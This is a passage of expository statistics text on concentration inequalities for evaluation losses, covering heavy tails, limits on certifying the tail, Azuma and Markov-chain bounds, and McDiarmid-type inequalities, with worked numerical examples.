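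With n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the variable takes the values ±31,623 s about once in a billion draws, and the sample mean has a one-in-a-million chance of missing the true mean by 32 standard deviations. The table gives margins in standard deviations for n = 1,000. The middle column assumes a sub-Gaussian loss whose σ equals its standard deviation, as it does for a normal variable.

| δ | Sub-Gaussian loss | Finite variance only |
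|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.086 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.17 | 32 |

Catoni's worst-case distribution changes with n and δ. If the distribution instead stays fixed and has a finite variance, the central limit theorem makes the sample mean nearly normal as n grows, and this weakness disappears. But an evaluator has one sample of a fixed size and doesn't know how large n must be for the approximation to hold. Catoni also found that on ordinary distributions, including mixtures of two or three normal distributions, other estimators could shorten the confidence interval by more than 25% for sample sizes from 100 to 2,000.

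A bound on the fourth moment reduces the margin a great deal. The kurtosis is the expected fourth power of the centred loss divided by the squared variance, and it is 3 for a normal variable. If the kurtosis is known to be at most 10, Catoni's upper bound on the sample mean's error for n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶ is 0.53 standard deviations. His lower bound for the worst such distribution is 0.26. The margin still grows quickly as δ shrinks, at the rate δ^(−1/4). Median-of-means and truncated estimators can get close to the sub-Gaussian margin from the same data when only the variance is known, so the sample mean leaves some of the information in the data unused.

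### A rare large loss

A bounded loss can have the same problems if the bound is large. Consider a loss that equals 100,000 with probability 10⁻⁵ and is otherwise 0, as might happen with a system that fails once in 100,000 uses at great expense. The risk is 1. A sample of 1,000 cases contains no failures with probability 0.99, and the empirical risk is then 0. Most of the other samples contain exactly one failure and have an empirical risk of 100, which is the smallest nonzero value possible at this sample size.

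The loss is bounded, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The table compares its margin at n = 1,000 with those of the other inequalities.

| Method | δ = 0.05 | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 4,295 | 8,517 |
| Smallest valid σ (Kearns–Saul) | 1,790 | 3,550 |
| Bernstein | 249 | 970 |
| Chebyshev | 45 | 10,000 |
| Exact | 1 | 199 |

The smallest valid σ is about 20,840, although the standard deviation is only 316. *Sharp Concentration Inequalities* (2026) gives losses of this zero-or-one type as the standard case in which a norm of the tail greatly exceeds the standard deviation, so bounds based on the norm may be loose. Chebyshev's inequality has the smallest margin at 5%, but it uses a variance that the evaluator would have to know in advance. In 99% of samples the sample variance is 0, so the usual normal interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is the single point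 0 and misses the risk. According to *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025), replacing the true variance with the sample variance doesn't always give a valid interval. Empirical Bernstein intervals correct for this by adding a term proportional to the range divided by n, which is in the hundreds in this example.

Better methods for bounded losses can't remove the difficulty. Suppose the evaluator knows the range and sees 1,000 zeros. If the failure probability were 0.0029 instead of 0.00001, this would still happen 5.5% of the time, so a valid 95% upper limit on the risk must be at least 290. The exact minimum is the range times 1 − δ^(1/n), or about 299. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that an interval due to Gaffke is asymptotically as good as possible in three senses, but the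 upper limit of any interval with guaranteed coverage must still be at least this high. At a failure probability of 0.00001, an evaluator would need about 300,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

### Whether a sample can certify the tail

Evaluators often know neither the range nor σ and would like to read them off the data. In 1956, Bahadur and Savage showed why this can't work in general. Their argument takes a few lines. Let the loss have any distribution P with risk R, and suppose a procedure computes from n data points an upper limit U that is valid for every distribution, so that U falls below the risk with probability at most δ. Now change P slightly. With a tiny probability q, replace the loss by an enormous value chosen so that the risk rises to at least R + B. A sample from the changed distribution contains no enormous value with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and in that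 case it looks exactly like a sample from P. Validity under the changed distribution therefore requires that, under P itself,

P( U < R + B ) ≤ δ / (1 − q)ⁿ.

Since q can be arbitrarily small, the right-hand side can be arbitrarily close to δ for any B. The procedure must therefore return an infinite limit with probability at least 1 − δ, even when the data come from a well-behaved distribution. For example, with n = 1,000 and q = 10⁻⁶, a loss of a billion adds 1,000 to the risk, but 99.9% of samples don't contain it.

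*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem for data that are unbounded in both directions, where no distribution-free interval for the mean can have finite length. Losses are usually non-negative, and Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, reaches the same conclusion for upper limits in that case. Non-negativity does allow lower limits. If the risk is at most 1, a loss of 20 or more has probability at most 5% by Markov's inequality, so large observed losses are evidence of a large risk. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) studies tests that assume only non-negativity and contrasts them with procedures that need a known upper bound, a variance or a tail condition.

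Certifying the tail directly is just as hard. *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2014) considers confidence bands, pairs of curves that enclose the whole distribution function with probability at least 1 − α. Even if the data are n samples from a mixture of normal distributions with variance one, the probability that such a band shows that less than a fraction ε of the distribution lies beyond some point is at most α/(1 − ε)ⁿ. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the band can certify a tail probability below 0.001 at most 13.6% of the time.

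The replacement argument also works if every distribution in question is sub-Gaussian, because adding a rare large value to a sub-Gaussian variable leaves it sub-Gaussian, with a larger σ. Knowing that the loss is sub-Gaussian or bounded is therefore useless for a finite sample unless we also know σ or the range. Similarly, Catoni notes that no confidence interval can be computed from the data if we know only that the variance is finite. Knowing the range, σ, or a bound on the variance or kurtosis makes an interval possible.

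### Estimating the sub-Gaussian parameter

Two recent papers estimate the size of the tail from data anyway. *Empirical Orlicz norms* (Mies, 2025) estimates the sub-Gaussian norm by replacing the expected value in its definition with the sample average. For any fixed sub-Gaussian distribution, this estimate converges to the true norm as the sample size n grows. For normal data the error shrinks only about as fast as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes roughly sixteen times as much data. Mies also proves that no estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence over all distributions with a norm of at most 1. However slowly a tolerance shrinks towards zero, for some of these distributions the estimate misses by more than the tolerance with probability close to 1.

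Liu, Xu and Xing (2026), in *Estimation of the sub-Gaussian Parameter*, estimate σ itself. Taking logarithms in the sub-Gaussian condition shows that the smallest valid σ² is the largest value of

L(λ) = (2/λ²) · ln E[exp(λX)]

over all λ, where X is the centred loss. At λ = 0 this function equals the variance. Liu and colleagues replace the expected value by the sample average and search for the maximum only over |λ| ≤ (ln n)^a, with a below 1/2. They limit the search because at large λ the sample version depends almost entirely on the few largest observations.

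If L has its maximum at moderate λ, as it does for a uniform variable, the error of the estimate shrinks like 1/√n. If L keeps rising, as it does for an equal mixture of two normal distributions with different variances, the far tail determines σ and the estimate converges very slowly. Over all sub-Gaussian distributions with a common limit on σ, no estimator has a worst-case error that tends to zero. Even for variables that lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case error shrinks only like 1/√(ln n), so going from a thousand to a million data points reduces it by a factor of about 1.4. The rare large loss shows why, because in 99% of samples every loss is 0 and the estimate of σ is 0, but the true value is 20,840.

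The estimator is more useful for detecting that a loss is not sub-Gaussian, because it then tends to infinity as n grows, and does so faster for heavier tails. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the estimate of σ² grows at least like n^(2/3)/ln n, or about fiftyfold between a thousand and a million data points. For the Laplace distribution, which has lighter, exponential tails, the guaranteed growth over the same range is about twofold. Liu and colleagues suggest plotting the sample version of L. Their confidence interval for σ² is plausible if the curve peaks inside the search interval, but may be unreliable if the curve is flat or still rising at the edge. They acknowledge that the conditions for their guarantees are hard to check from data.

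They apply their method to permutation tests, which compare a test statistic with its values on randomly shuffled data. Such statistics are often bounded by construction, so the evaluator knows beforehand that they are sub-Gaussian and needs only a value for σ. In six comparisons on genetic data, their method confirmed more gene-function labels than a standard extreme-value method in one, fewer in four, and the same number in one.

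### Signs of trouble in the data

A sample can provide evidence against a tail assumption, but it can't prove that the assumption holds. These observations should make an evaluator doubt that a sub-Gaussian bound applies.

- A loss lies too far from the risk for the assumed σ. Among 1,000 sub-Gaussian losses, the probability that any of them is more than 4.6σ from its expected value is at most 5%.
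- The largest loss divided by n is about as large as the stated margin. A single data point then moves the average as much as the bound allows for the whole sample.
- The largest loss grows quickly with the sample. Between a thousand and a million draws, the typical maximum goes from 3.1 to 4.8 for a standard normal variable, from 6.9 to 13.8 for an exponential one, and from 10 to 100 for the Pareto variable above.
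- The sample variance, or the estimate of σ, keeps rising as data accumulate, often in sudden jumps.
- A plot of the fraction of losses above x against x, with both axes logarithmic, is close to a straight line at the upper end. This is the pattern of a power law.
- The largest possible loss is far above the largest observed one. Three times the largest possible loss divided by n is roughly the risk that a sample without any such loss can't exclude at the 95% level. In the rare-loss example this is 300, and the evaluator has to get the figure of 100,000 from knowledge of the system, since 99% of samples show only zeros.

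## Checking whether the losses depend on one another

If the losses depend on one another, the MGF of their sum may not factor into the product of their individual MGFs, so the proof of the general Hoeffding inequality can fail even when every loss is bounded.

### Dependence without any restriction

Suppose a test script mistakenly records a single answer 1,000 times, and the model errs on half of all questions. The empirical risk is then either 0 or 1, so it always differs from the true risk by 0.5. If the 1,000 answers were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the probability of a difference that large by about 10⁻²¹⁷.

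Hölder's inequality bounds the expected value of a product without any assumption about dependence. It implies that the sum of n losses, each sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, is sub-Gaussian with parameter nσ. The average therefore has parameter σ, the same as a single loss, whereas independence would give σ/√n. No better bound holds in general, because the losses could all be identical copies, in which case their average equals a single loss.

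Partial repetition weakens the bound less than full repetition does. If the 1,000 answers come from 100 independent questions with ten attempts each, the evaluator can average the attempts for each question and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 100 averages. The margin at δ = 0.05 is then 0.136, compared with 0.043 for 1,000 independent answers, and it is valid however the ten attempts at a question depend on one another.

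Checking pairs of losses for correlation cannot rule out dependence. For example, suppose we toss ten fair coins, score each as +1 or −1, and multiply the scores within each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of the coins. Any two of these products are independent fair signs. But all ten coins score +1 with probability 1/1,024, which makes every product, and so their average, equal to 1. For 1,023 fully independent fair signs, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of an average of 1 by 10⁻²²².

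### Azuma's inequality

A gambler who bets on fair coin tosses may choose each stake after seeing the earlier results. The winnings X₁, X₂, … depend on one another through the stakes, but each has expected value zero given the earlier tosses, so they form a martingale difference sequence. If no stake exceeds b, the total obeys a Hoeffding-type bound, which Azuma published in 1967.

The proof conditions on the past one step at a time. Let Sₙ = X₁ + … + Xₙ. The history before the last step determines Sₙ₋₁, so

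E[exp(λSₙ)] = E[ exp(λSₙ₋₁) · E[exp(λXₙ) | history] ].

Given the history, Xₙ has expected value zero and lies between −b and b. Hoeffding's lemma therefore bounds the inner expected value by exp(λ²b²/2), whatever the history was. This constant can move outside the outer expected value, which leaves

E[exp(λSₙ)] ≤ exp(λ²b²/2) · E[exp(λSₙ₋₁)].

Repeating the step for the other terms gives E[exp(λSₙ)] ≤ exp(nλ²b²/2). Markov's inequality with λ = ε/b² then yields Azuma's inequality:

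P(Sₙ ≥ nε) ≤ exp( −nε²/(2b²) ).

*A Simpler Proof of Kakutani's Conjecture on Random Subdivision and Its Generalizations* (2025) has the same proof in an appendix. With b = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the two-sided margin for the average is 0.086, the same as for independent fair signs. *Large deviation exponential inequalities for supermartingales* (Fan, Grama and Liu, 2012) uses a slightly stronger version in which the same bound covers the largest of S₁, …, Sₙ, so it holds even if the gambler chooses when to stop.

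Azuma's inequality also applies to a learner who updates a hypothesis after every data point. Let Xᵢ be the loss of the current hypothesis on the i-th data point, minus that hypothesis's risk. The learner chose the hypothesis from earlier data, so Xᵢ has expected value zero given the history. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Xᵢ lies in an interval of width 1 given the history, and the constant is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality. After 1,000 data points, the average loss is within 0.043 of the average risk of the hypotheses used, with probability at least 95%.

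The proof uses boundedness only to bound the inner expected value. It also works if E[exp(λXᵢ) | history] is at most exp(λ²σᵢ²/2) after every history, for fixed numbers σᵢ. The bound then becomes exp(−n²ε²/(2V)), where V is the sum of the σᵢ². *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) uses this version to show that the expected absolute value of the average is at most √(2πV)/n, which is 0.079 for n = 1,000 and every σᵢ = 1.

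### A shared random scale

A sub-Gaussian condition on each term's own distribution doesn't bound the inner expected value. Let G be a standard normal variable and let e₁, …, eₙ be independent Rademacher variables, also independent of G. Define the scale A = |G| and

Xᵢ = A · eᵢ.

Losses can depend on one another through a shared random scale, as when a gambler draws one random stake before the first toss and keeps it for every toss, or when forecast errors share one day's market volatility.

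Each Xᵢ is standard normal, because a standard normal variable equals its absolute value times an independent random sign. Each has expected value zero given A and the earlier signs, so the Xᵢ form a martingale difference sequence. They are therefore uncorrelated, and their sum has variance n, as it would if they were independent.

The sum divided by √n equals A times (e₁ + … + eₙ)/√n. By the central limit theorem, the second factor is close to a standard normal variable H that is independent of A. The normalized sum therefore behaves like the product GH of two independent normal variables. For GH to reach a large t, the factors can take the values s and t/s, and the normal densities give this combination a weight of about exp(−s²/2 − t²/(2s²)). The weight is largest at s = √t, where it equals exp(−t). The exact tail is

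P(|GH| ≥ t) ≈ 2 exp(−t)/√(2πt) for large t,

which falls exponentially in t instead of t².

At t = 10 the probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, but the sub-Gaussian formula 2 exp(−t²/2) gives 4 × 10⁻²². A product of 10 can come from two factors of about 3.2, each an unusual but possible value for a normal variable.

The table compares margins for the average at n = 1,000.

| δ | Sub-Gaussian formula with σ = 1 | Shared scale |
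|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.086 | 0.069 |
| 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.17 | 0.39 |

The formula is valid at δ = 5% and fails only when δ is below about 2%, so a simulation that checks coverage at the 95% level would not detect the failure.

The conditioning step shows where the proof fails. After the first loss, the history reveals A = |X₁|, and the next MGF is

E[exp(λX₂) | X₁] = (exp(λ|X₁|) + exp(−λ|X₁|))/2.

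At λ = 1, the conditional MGF of X₂ given X₁ = 3 is about 10, while its unconditional MGF is only 1.65. The conditional MGF has no upper bound over the possible values of X₁.

The sum is still sub-Gaussian, but its smallest valid parameter is n, the same as for n identical copies. With probability 2¹⁻ⁿ all the signs agree and the sum is nA or −nA, and for very large λ this rare event accounts for nearly all of the MGF.

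A longer sample doesn't help an evaluator detect the problem, because every loss in the sample shares a single draw of A. The losses are uncorrelated, but their absolute values are identical here and would be correlated in less extreme cases. An evaluator should therefore examine absolute or squared deviations as well as the losses, preferably across several separate runs.

### Rates under a marginal condition

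In the shared-scale example, the probability that the sum reaches n is roughly exp(−√n), because this event corresponds to t = √n. For n = 1,000, the probability is about 10⁻¹⁵, whereas the sub-Gaussian formula gives 10⁻²¹⁷.

Fan, Grama and Liu prove that the decay can't be slower than this order. If the Xᵢ form a martingale difference sequence and E[exp(Xᵢ²)] stays below a common constant, then the probability that any of S₁, …, Sₙ reaches n is at most C exp(−√n/4), where C doesn't depend on n.

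The proof splits each term at a level u. After recentring, the parts below u form a martingale difference sequence with terms of at most 2u, and Azuma's inequality bounds their contribution by about exp(−n/(16u²)). The parts above u are rare, and their variance gives a bound of order exp(−u²), up to factors that are powers of n and u. Raising u improves the second bound but weakens the first. Both exponents equal −√n/4 when u = n^(1/4)/2.

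For the matching lower bound, Fan, Grama and Liu multiply Rademacher signs by one shared positive variable, whose tail falls like exp(−x²) apart from a power of x. The sum reaches n if the shared variable exceeds n^(1/4) and the signs add up to at least n^(3/4). For n = 10,000, these thresholds are 10 and 1,000. The probability of both events is at least exp(−3√n) for large n, so no theorem under this condition can give a bound with a power of n above 1/2 in the exponent.

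The same balance works for other tails. If E[exp(|Xᵢ|^p)] is bounded, the best power of n in the exponent is p/(p + 2). For p = 1, the sub-exponential case, this is 1/3, which Lesigne and Volný found in 2001. *On the tradeoff between almost sure error tolerance and mean deviation frequency* (2023) gives their theorem with constants: if E[exp(|Xᵢ|)] is bounded, the probability that the average exceeds ε in absolute value is, for large n, at most about exp(−ε^(2/3) n^(1/3)/2), so doubling the exponent takes eight times as much data.

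The table gives the order of the probability that the sum reaches n. When a condition is imposed on the losses given their history, its constants must be the same for every history.

| Condition on each term | Independent or conditional | Marginal only |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | exp(−cn) | exp(−cn) |
| Sub-Gaussian | exp(−cn) | exp(−c n^(1/2)) |
| Sub-exponential | exp(−cn) | exp(−c n^(1/3)) |
| E[exp(√\|X\|)] bounded | exp(−c n^(1/2)) | exp(−c n^(1/5)) |
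| Fourth moment bounded | c/n³ | c/n² |

Liu and Watbled (2008) restored the full rate in the sub-exponential row by requiring the condition to hold conditionally on the past, in *Exponential inequalities for martingales and asymptotic properties of the free energy*. Fan (2015) did the same for the two heavier tails below it in *Deviation inequalities for martingales with applications to linear regressions*.

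Lesigne and Volný's example is ergodic, meaning that averages over one long run converge to expected values. The shared-scale sequence is not, since the long-run average of |Xᵢ| is A. Lesigne and Volný's example therefore avoids the possible objection that a scale drawn only once is artificial.

Another possible remedy, controlling the total conditional variance, helps only partly. In the example this variance is nA², which can be far larger than n. A second theorem by Fan, Grama and Liu bounds the probability that the sum gets large while the total conditional variance stays small. For sub-Gaussian terms whose total conditional variance is always at most a constant times n, it gives a bound of order exp(−c n^(2/3)), which is stronger than exp(−c√n) but weaker than exp(−cn).

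Su and Sun (2026), in *Optimal High-Dimensional Martingale CLTs over Rectangles*, find a similar gap between conditional and marginal conditions, even when the sum of the conditional covariance matrices is fixed. They ask how large d can be if a normal approximation is to hold jointly for d sums of n terms, such as the scores of d models on the same data. For terms that are bounded, or conditionally sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential, ln d must be small compared with n^(1/3). For terms that are only marginally sub-Gaussian, the threshold falls to n^(1/4), and for marginally sub-exponential terms it falls to n^(1/5). At n = 1,000,000, these powers are 100, about 32 and about 16. The gap remains because a marginal condition still lets the distribution of a term change drastically after a rare history.

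### Conditional tail conditions

Shamir (2011), in *A Variant of Azuma's Inequality for Martingales with Subgaussian Tails*, gives a repair for proofs that control tail probabilities instead of MGFs. The condition is that after every history, and for every a > 0, the probabilities of Zₜ > a and Zₜ < −a are both at most b exp(−ca²). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(Z₁ + … + Zₙ)/n ≤ √( 28 b ln(1/δ) / (cn) ).

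The proof uses the tail condition to bound the conditional moment generating function by exp(7bλ²/c), then conditions one step at a time as in Azuma's inequality. The shared-scale example violates the tail condition because, after a first loss of 5, every later loss is 5 or −5.

The constant 28 makes the margin much wider. For b = 1 and c = 1/2, which a standard normal variable satisfies, the one-sided margin at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 is 0.41, compared with 0.077 under a conditional MGF condition with σ = 1. Shamir expects that the constant can be improved, and Rigollet and Hütter's conversion from tails to MGFs, applied after each history, already reduces the margin to 0.22. Proving the MGF condition directly avoids this extra width.

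Attia and Koren (2024), in *A Note on High-Probability Analysis of Algorithms*, reduce the problem to bounded variables. They replace each term with a bounded one that still has mean zero and equals the original with probability at least 1 − δ/n. They redraw any value outside a certain radius and occasionally substitute a compensating value to bring the mean back to zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the n terms changes, so a result about the bounded sequence carries over to the original.

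Their tail condition must also hold given any possible history, so the theorem doesn't contradict the shared-scale example. The resulting bound is looser than Shamir's by a factor of order √ln(n/δ). For conditionally standard normal terms with n = 1,000 and a total failure probability of 5%, this factor is about 3.5. With the other constants, it gives a margin of 1.7, which is more than the standard deviation of a single term. The reduction is more useful for an algorithm already analysed under bounded noise, such as stochastic gradient descent, because it extends the analysis to sub-Gaussian, sub-exponential and other light-tailed noise without a new proof.

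When the signs are fair and independent of the magnitudes, an alternative that needs no tail condition is to divide the sum by √(X₁² + … + Xₙ²). In the shared-scale example, this ratio equals (e₁ + … + eₙ)/√n, so the scale cancels. Hoeffding's inequality then shows that the sum is at most 2.72 √(X₁² + … + Xₙ²) in absolute value with probability at least 95%. Fan uses this ratio for independent symmetric variables and includes all the magnitudes in the history from the start.

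### Bounded functions of a Markov chain

Many dependent losses are not martingale differences. In a time series, for example, a large forecast error today may make a large error tomorrow more likely, so the expected value of the next error depends on the past. A common model for such data is a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current one.

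Suppose the chain is stationary, so that every state has the same distribution, and the i-th loss is a function f of the i-th state. The spectral gap measures how quickly the current state's influence on later states fades. For any function g of the state with mean zero, the next value of g has a best prediction based on the current state. Let ρ be the largest possible ratio, over all such g, of the standard deviation of this prediction to the standard deviation of g. The absolute spectral gap is 1 − ρ, and ρ = 0 when the states are independent.

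Miasojedow (2012), in *Hoeffding's inequalities for geometrically ergodic Markov chains on general state space*, proved a Hoeffding-type inequality for bounded functions of such chains. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, extended it to functions that change from step to step. For losses between a and b,

P( |empirical risk − risk| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)) · 2nε²/(b−a)² ).

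Dependence reduces the effective sample size from n to n(1−ρ)/(1+ρ). With ρ = 0.9, 1,000 losses are equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and the margin for losses between 0 and 1 grows from 0.043 to 0.19.

The factor (1+ρ)/(1−ρ) is the best possible. Suppose a chain of fair signs repeats its current value with probability ρ and otherwise draws a new one. Two values k steps apart have correlation ρᵏ, so the variance of the sum of n values is about n(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …) = n(1+ρ)/(1−ρ). Since σ² cannot be smaller than the variance, no smaller multiple of n would be valid. Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, calls this repeating chain the laziest one with a given ρ. His proof first bounds the MGF for any chain by a product of one factor per step, each computed for the repeating chain. He then bounds each of these factors by applying Hoeffding's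 lemma to a variable that takes only the values a and b.

If the same function applies at every step, negative correlation doesn't weaken the Hoeffding bound. A two-state chain that switches with probability 0.9 has ρ = 0.8, which would divide the effective sample size by nine, but Fan, Jiang and Sun show that the ordinary bound still holds. For chains that don't start from the stationary distribution, they show that the probability of a given deviation increases by at most a factor of C if the starting density is at most C times the stationary one.

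Chen, Gupta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* that older theorems often require a chain to be able to jump almost anywhere within a few steps, which a robot arm can't do. They obtain Hoeffding-type bounds from weaker kinds of convergence when the function being averaged is suitably smooth. If it is bounded and Lipschitz, for instance, the chain only has to converge fast enough when convergence is measured with such functions.

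### The repeating chain with normal values

One might expect the bound for Markov chains to extend to sub-Gaussian functions, with σ² in place of (b−a)²/4. Fan, Jiang and Sun show that it doesn't. Their counterexample is the repeating chain with standard normal values. With probability ρⁿ⁻¹ the chain repeats its first value throughout, and the sum is then nX₁. The MGF of the sum is therefore at least

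ρⁿ⁻¹ exp(λ²n²/2).

A Hoeffding-type bound requires a moment generating function of at most exp(λ²nK/2) for some constant K. Once n exceeds K, a large enough λ violates this.

A shorter run at a high value shows how much the probability bound loses. Suppose X₁ is at least n/k and the chain repeats it for the next k − 1 steps. The first k terms then add up to at least n, and by symmetry the rest have at least an even chance of not lowering the total. If N is a standard normal variable,

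P(X₁ + … + Xₙ ≥ n) ≥ ½ · ρ^(k−1) · P(N ≥ n/k).

Apart from factors that matter little for large n, the right-hand side is exp(−E), where

E = k ln(1/ρ) + n²/(2k²).

A longer run is less likely but doesn't need such a high value. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives k³ = n²/ln(1/ρ). At this k the first term of E equals (n ln(1/ρ))^(2/3) and the second is half as large, so

E = 1.5 (n ln(1/ρ))^(2/3).

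The probability that the sum reaches n is therefore at least exp(−C n^(2/3)) for some constant C, so no bound of the form exp(−cn) can hold.

With ρ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the best run has 113 steps at a value of 8.85. It gives a probability of at least 4 × 10⁻⁵³, whereas the extended formula would give 4 × 10⁻⁷³, but both are far too small to matter in practice. The failure matters when the chain is slow. With ρ = 0.99 and the same n, the probability that the average reaches 3 is at least 6 × 10⁻⁸, because the chain may start above 3 and never move, but the formula gives 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

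The rate n^(2/3) is also the correct one. The chain consists of independent runs, and each run contributes its length times a normal value. The MGF of this product has the square of the run's length in its exponent, so it is infinite for every positive λ. The sum of sub-Gaussian losses is therefore a sum of independent heavy-tailed variables, and its large deviations come from a single run with a very large contribution. Lanzinger and Stadtmüller's inequality for such variables, which Fan, Grama and Liu quote, gives an upper bound of the same order.

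A different chain with the same normal distribution and the same ρ keeps the exponential rate. Let

Xᵢ = ρXᵢ₋₁ + √(1−ρ²) Wᵢ,

where the Wᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The sum of n terms is normal with variance at most n(1+ρ)/(1−ρ), so the formula holds exactly as one would have hoped. At ρ = 0.99 and n = 1,000, the probability that the average reaches 3 is at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Splitting the sum into a martingale and a small remainder explains the difference. *Martingale approximation of non-stationary stochastic processes* (2023) studies decompositions of the form Xᵢ = Yᵢ + Uᵢ − Uᵢ₊₁, where the Yᵢ are martingale differences and the U terms cancel in the sum except for the first and last. For both chains, Yᵢ = (Xᵢ − ρXᵢ₋₁)/(1−ρ). In the second chain, Yᵢ is a constant times Wᵢ, so it has the same distribution whatever the history. In the repeating chain, Yᵢ equals Xᵢ₋₁ with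 probability ρ, so its spread grows with |Xᵢ₋₁| and it is not conditionally sub-Gaussian with any fixed parameter. An evaluator with unbounded losses from a Markov chain therefore has to check the spectral gap, the distribution of a single loss, and how the next loss is distributed after an extreme one.

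## Checking statistics that are not simple averages

Evaluators also report medians, largest losses, lengths of error vectors and average differences between pairs of data points. Such a statistic f(X₁, …, Xₙ) of independent inputs is not a sum of independent terms, so its MGF does not factor into n separate MGFs. We can still write f − E[f] as a sum of martingale differences. Whether sub-Gaussian inputs are enough for a Hoeffding-type bound depends on how f responds to its inputs and on the distance in which it is Lipschitz.

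### McDiarmid's inequality

A statistic has bounded differences if changing the i-th input alone changes f by at most cᵢ, whatever the values of the other inputs. McDiarmid's inequality covers every such statistic of independent inputs:

P( |f − E[f]| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²) ).

For the average of losses between 0 and 1, each cᵢ is 1/n and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's inequality. For the average absolute difference over all pairs of losses in the sample, each loss appears in n − 1 of the n(n−1)/2 pairs, so cᵢ = 2/n, and the margin at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 is 0.086. The bound is much looser for the median. If the losses split almost evenly between 0 and 1, changing one loss can move the median from 0 to 1. Then cᵢ = 1, and the margin with the same n and δ is 43, even though the median is always between 0 and 1.

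The proof reveals the inputs one at a time and tracks the expected value of f. Let

Vᵢ = E[f | X₁, …, Xᵢ] − E[f | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁].

The Vᵢ form a martingale difference sequence and add up to f − E[f]. Given the history, Vᵢ depends only on Xᵢ. Because the inputs are independent, changing Xᵢ does not affect the distribution of the later inputs, so it shifts the conditional expectation of f by at most cᵢ. Hence Vᵢ lies in an interval of width cᵢ, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds its conditional MGF by exp(λ²cᵢ²/8) after every history. A tail bound for f then follows by the conditioning argument behind Azuma's inequality.

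If the inputs are unbounded, the cᵢ are usually infinite and the inequality gives only a trivial bound. But the proof uses the cᵢ only to bound the conditional MGF, so any other bound on the MGF that holds after every history would also work.

### Replacing the range with a subgaussian diameter

*Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability* (Kontorovich, 2013) gives a concentration bound for Lipschitz functions that can apply to unbounded inputs. It uses the subgaussian diameter Δᵢ, which is the smallest valid subgaussian parameter σ for the distance between two independent copies of the i-th input, multiplied by a random sign. For a standard normal input, this signed distance is normal with variance 2, so Δᵢ = √2 even though the input's range is infinite. For a bounded input, Δᵢ is at most the width of its range.

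Suppose f has Lipschitz constant 1 in l1 distance, so that it changes by at most the sum of the distances its inputs move. Then

P( |f − E[f]| > t ) ≤ 2 exp( −t² / (2(Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²)) ).

The proof uses the same Vᵢ. Given the history, Vᵢ is an average of differences f(…, y, …) − f(…, y′, …), where y is the actual input and y′ is an independent copy. Since the exponential is convex, the conditional MGF of Vᵢ is at most the expected exponential of λ times such a difference. Swapping y and y′ flips the sign of the difference without changing the probabilities, so only its size matters, and the Lipschitz condition limits that size to the distance between y and y′. The conditional MGF is therefore at most exp(λ²Δᵢ²/2). This bound does not depend on the history, so the conditional tail condition holds automatically.

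This bound gives a wider margin. For the average of 1,000 standard normal losses at δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.12, compared with 0.086 from the general Hoeffding inequality. For bounded inputs, the exponent can be as small as a quarter of McDiarmid's, which doubles the margin.

Kontorovich compares McDiarmid's inequality with a bound based on the subgaussian diameter, using inputs that take each value x among ±1 and ±n with probability proportional to exp(−x²). The values ±n are so rare that the subgaussian diameter stays at about √2, which gives a margin of 0.12 for the average of n = 1,000 such inputs. McDiarmid's inequality gives a margin of 86 because changing one input can change the average by as much as 2.

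### Statistics without a Lipschitz constant

Maurer and Pontil drop the distance altogether. Hold all inputs except the k-th at fixed values x and subtract the mean. What remains is a random variable that depends only on Xₖ. Let Nₖ(x) be its sub-Gaussian norm, which Maurer and Pontil define through moments, as the largest value of (E|Z|^p)^(1/p)/√p over p ≥ 1. Their theorem is

P( f − E[f] > t ) ≤ exp( −t² / (32e · V) ),

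where V is the supremum of N₁(x)² + … + Nₙ(x)² over all x.

The theorem is more useful for showing that a statistic concentrates than for computing a margin, because its constant, 32e, is about 87. For the average of 1,000 standard normal losses, the two-sided margin at δ = 0.05 is 0.45, more than five times the margin from the general Hoeffding inequality. The final minimization in the written proof gives 64e instead of 32e, so a cautious user would multiply this margin by √2.

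The product of two independent standard normal variables, f(x, y) = xy, shows why V must be a supremum. For fixed y, f is normal with standard deviation |y|, so its norm is proportional to |y|. Since |y| has no upper limit, V is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. Averaging over y instead would make V about 1.3 and yield the bound exp(−t²/111). The true tail falls only like exp(−t), as in the shared-scale example, so this bound would be false once t exceeds about 115.

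Maurer and Pontil's proof uses a supremum because it involves tilting, which means weighting the distribution by exp(γf). The proof bounds the effect of tilting by the sum of the effects for the individual inputs, and that sum has to be averaged over the tilted distribution of the other inputs, not the original one. Tilting by xy favours pairs in which both values are large, and the spread of xy given y is greatest for those pairs. A supremum over x gives a bound that holds for every tilt.

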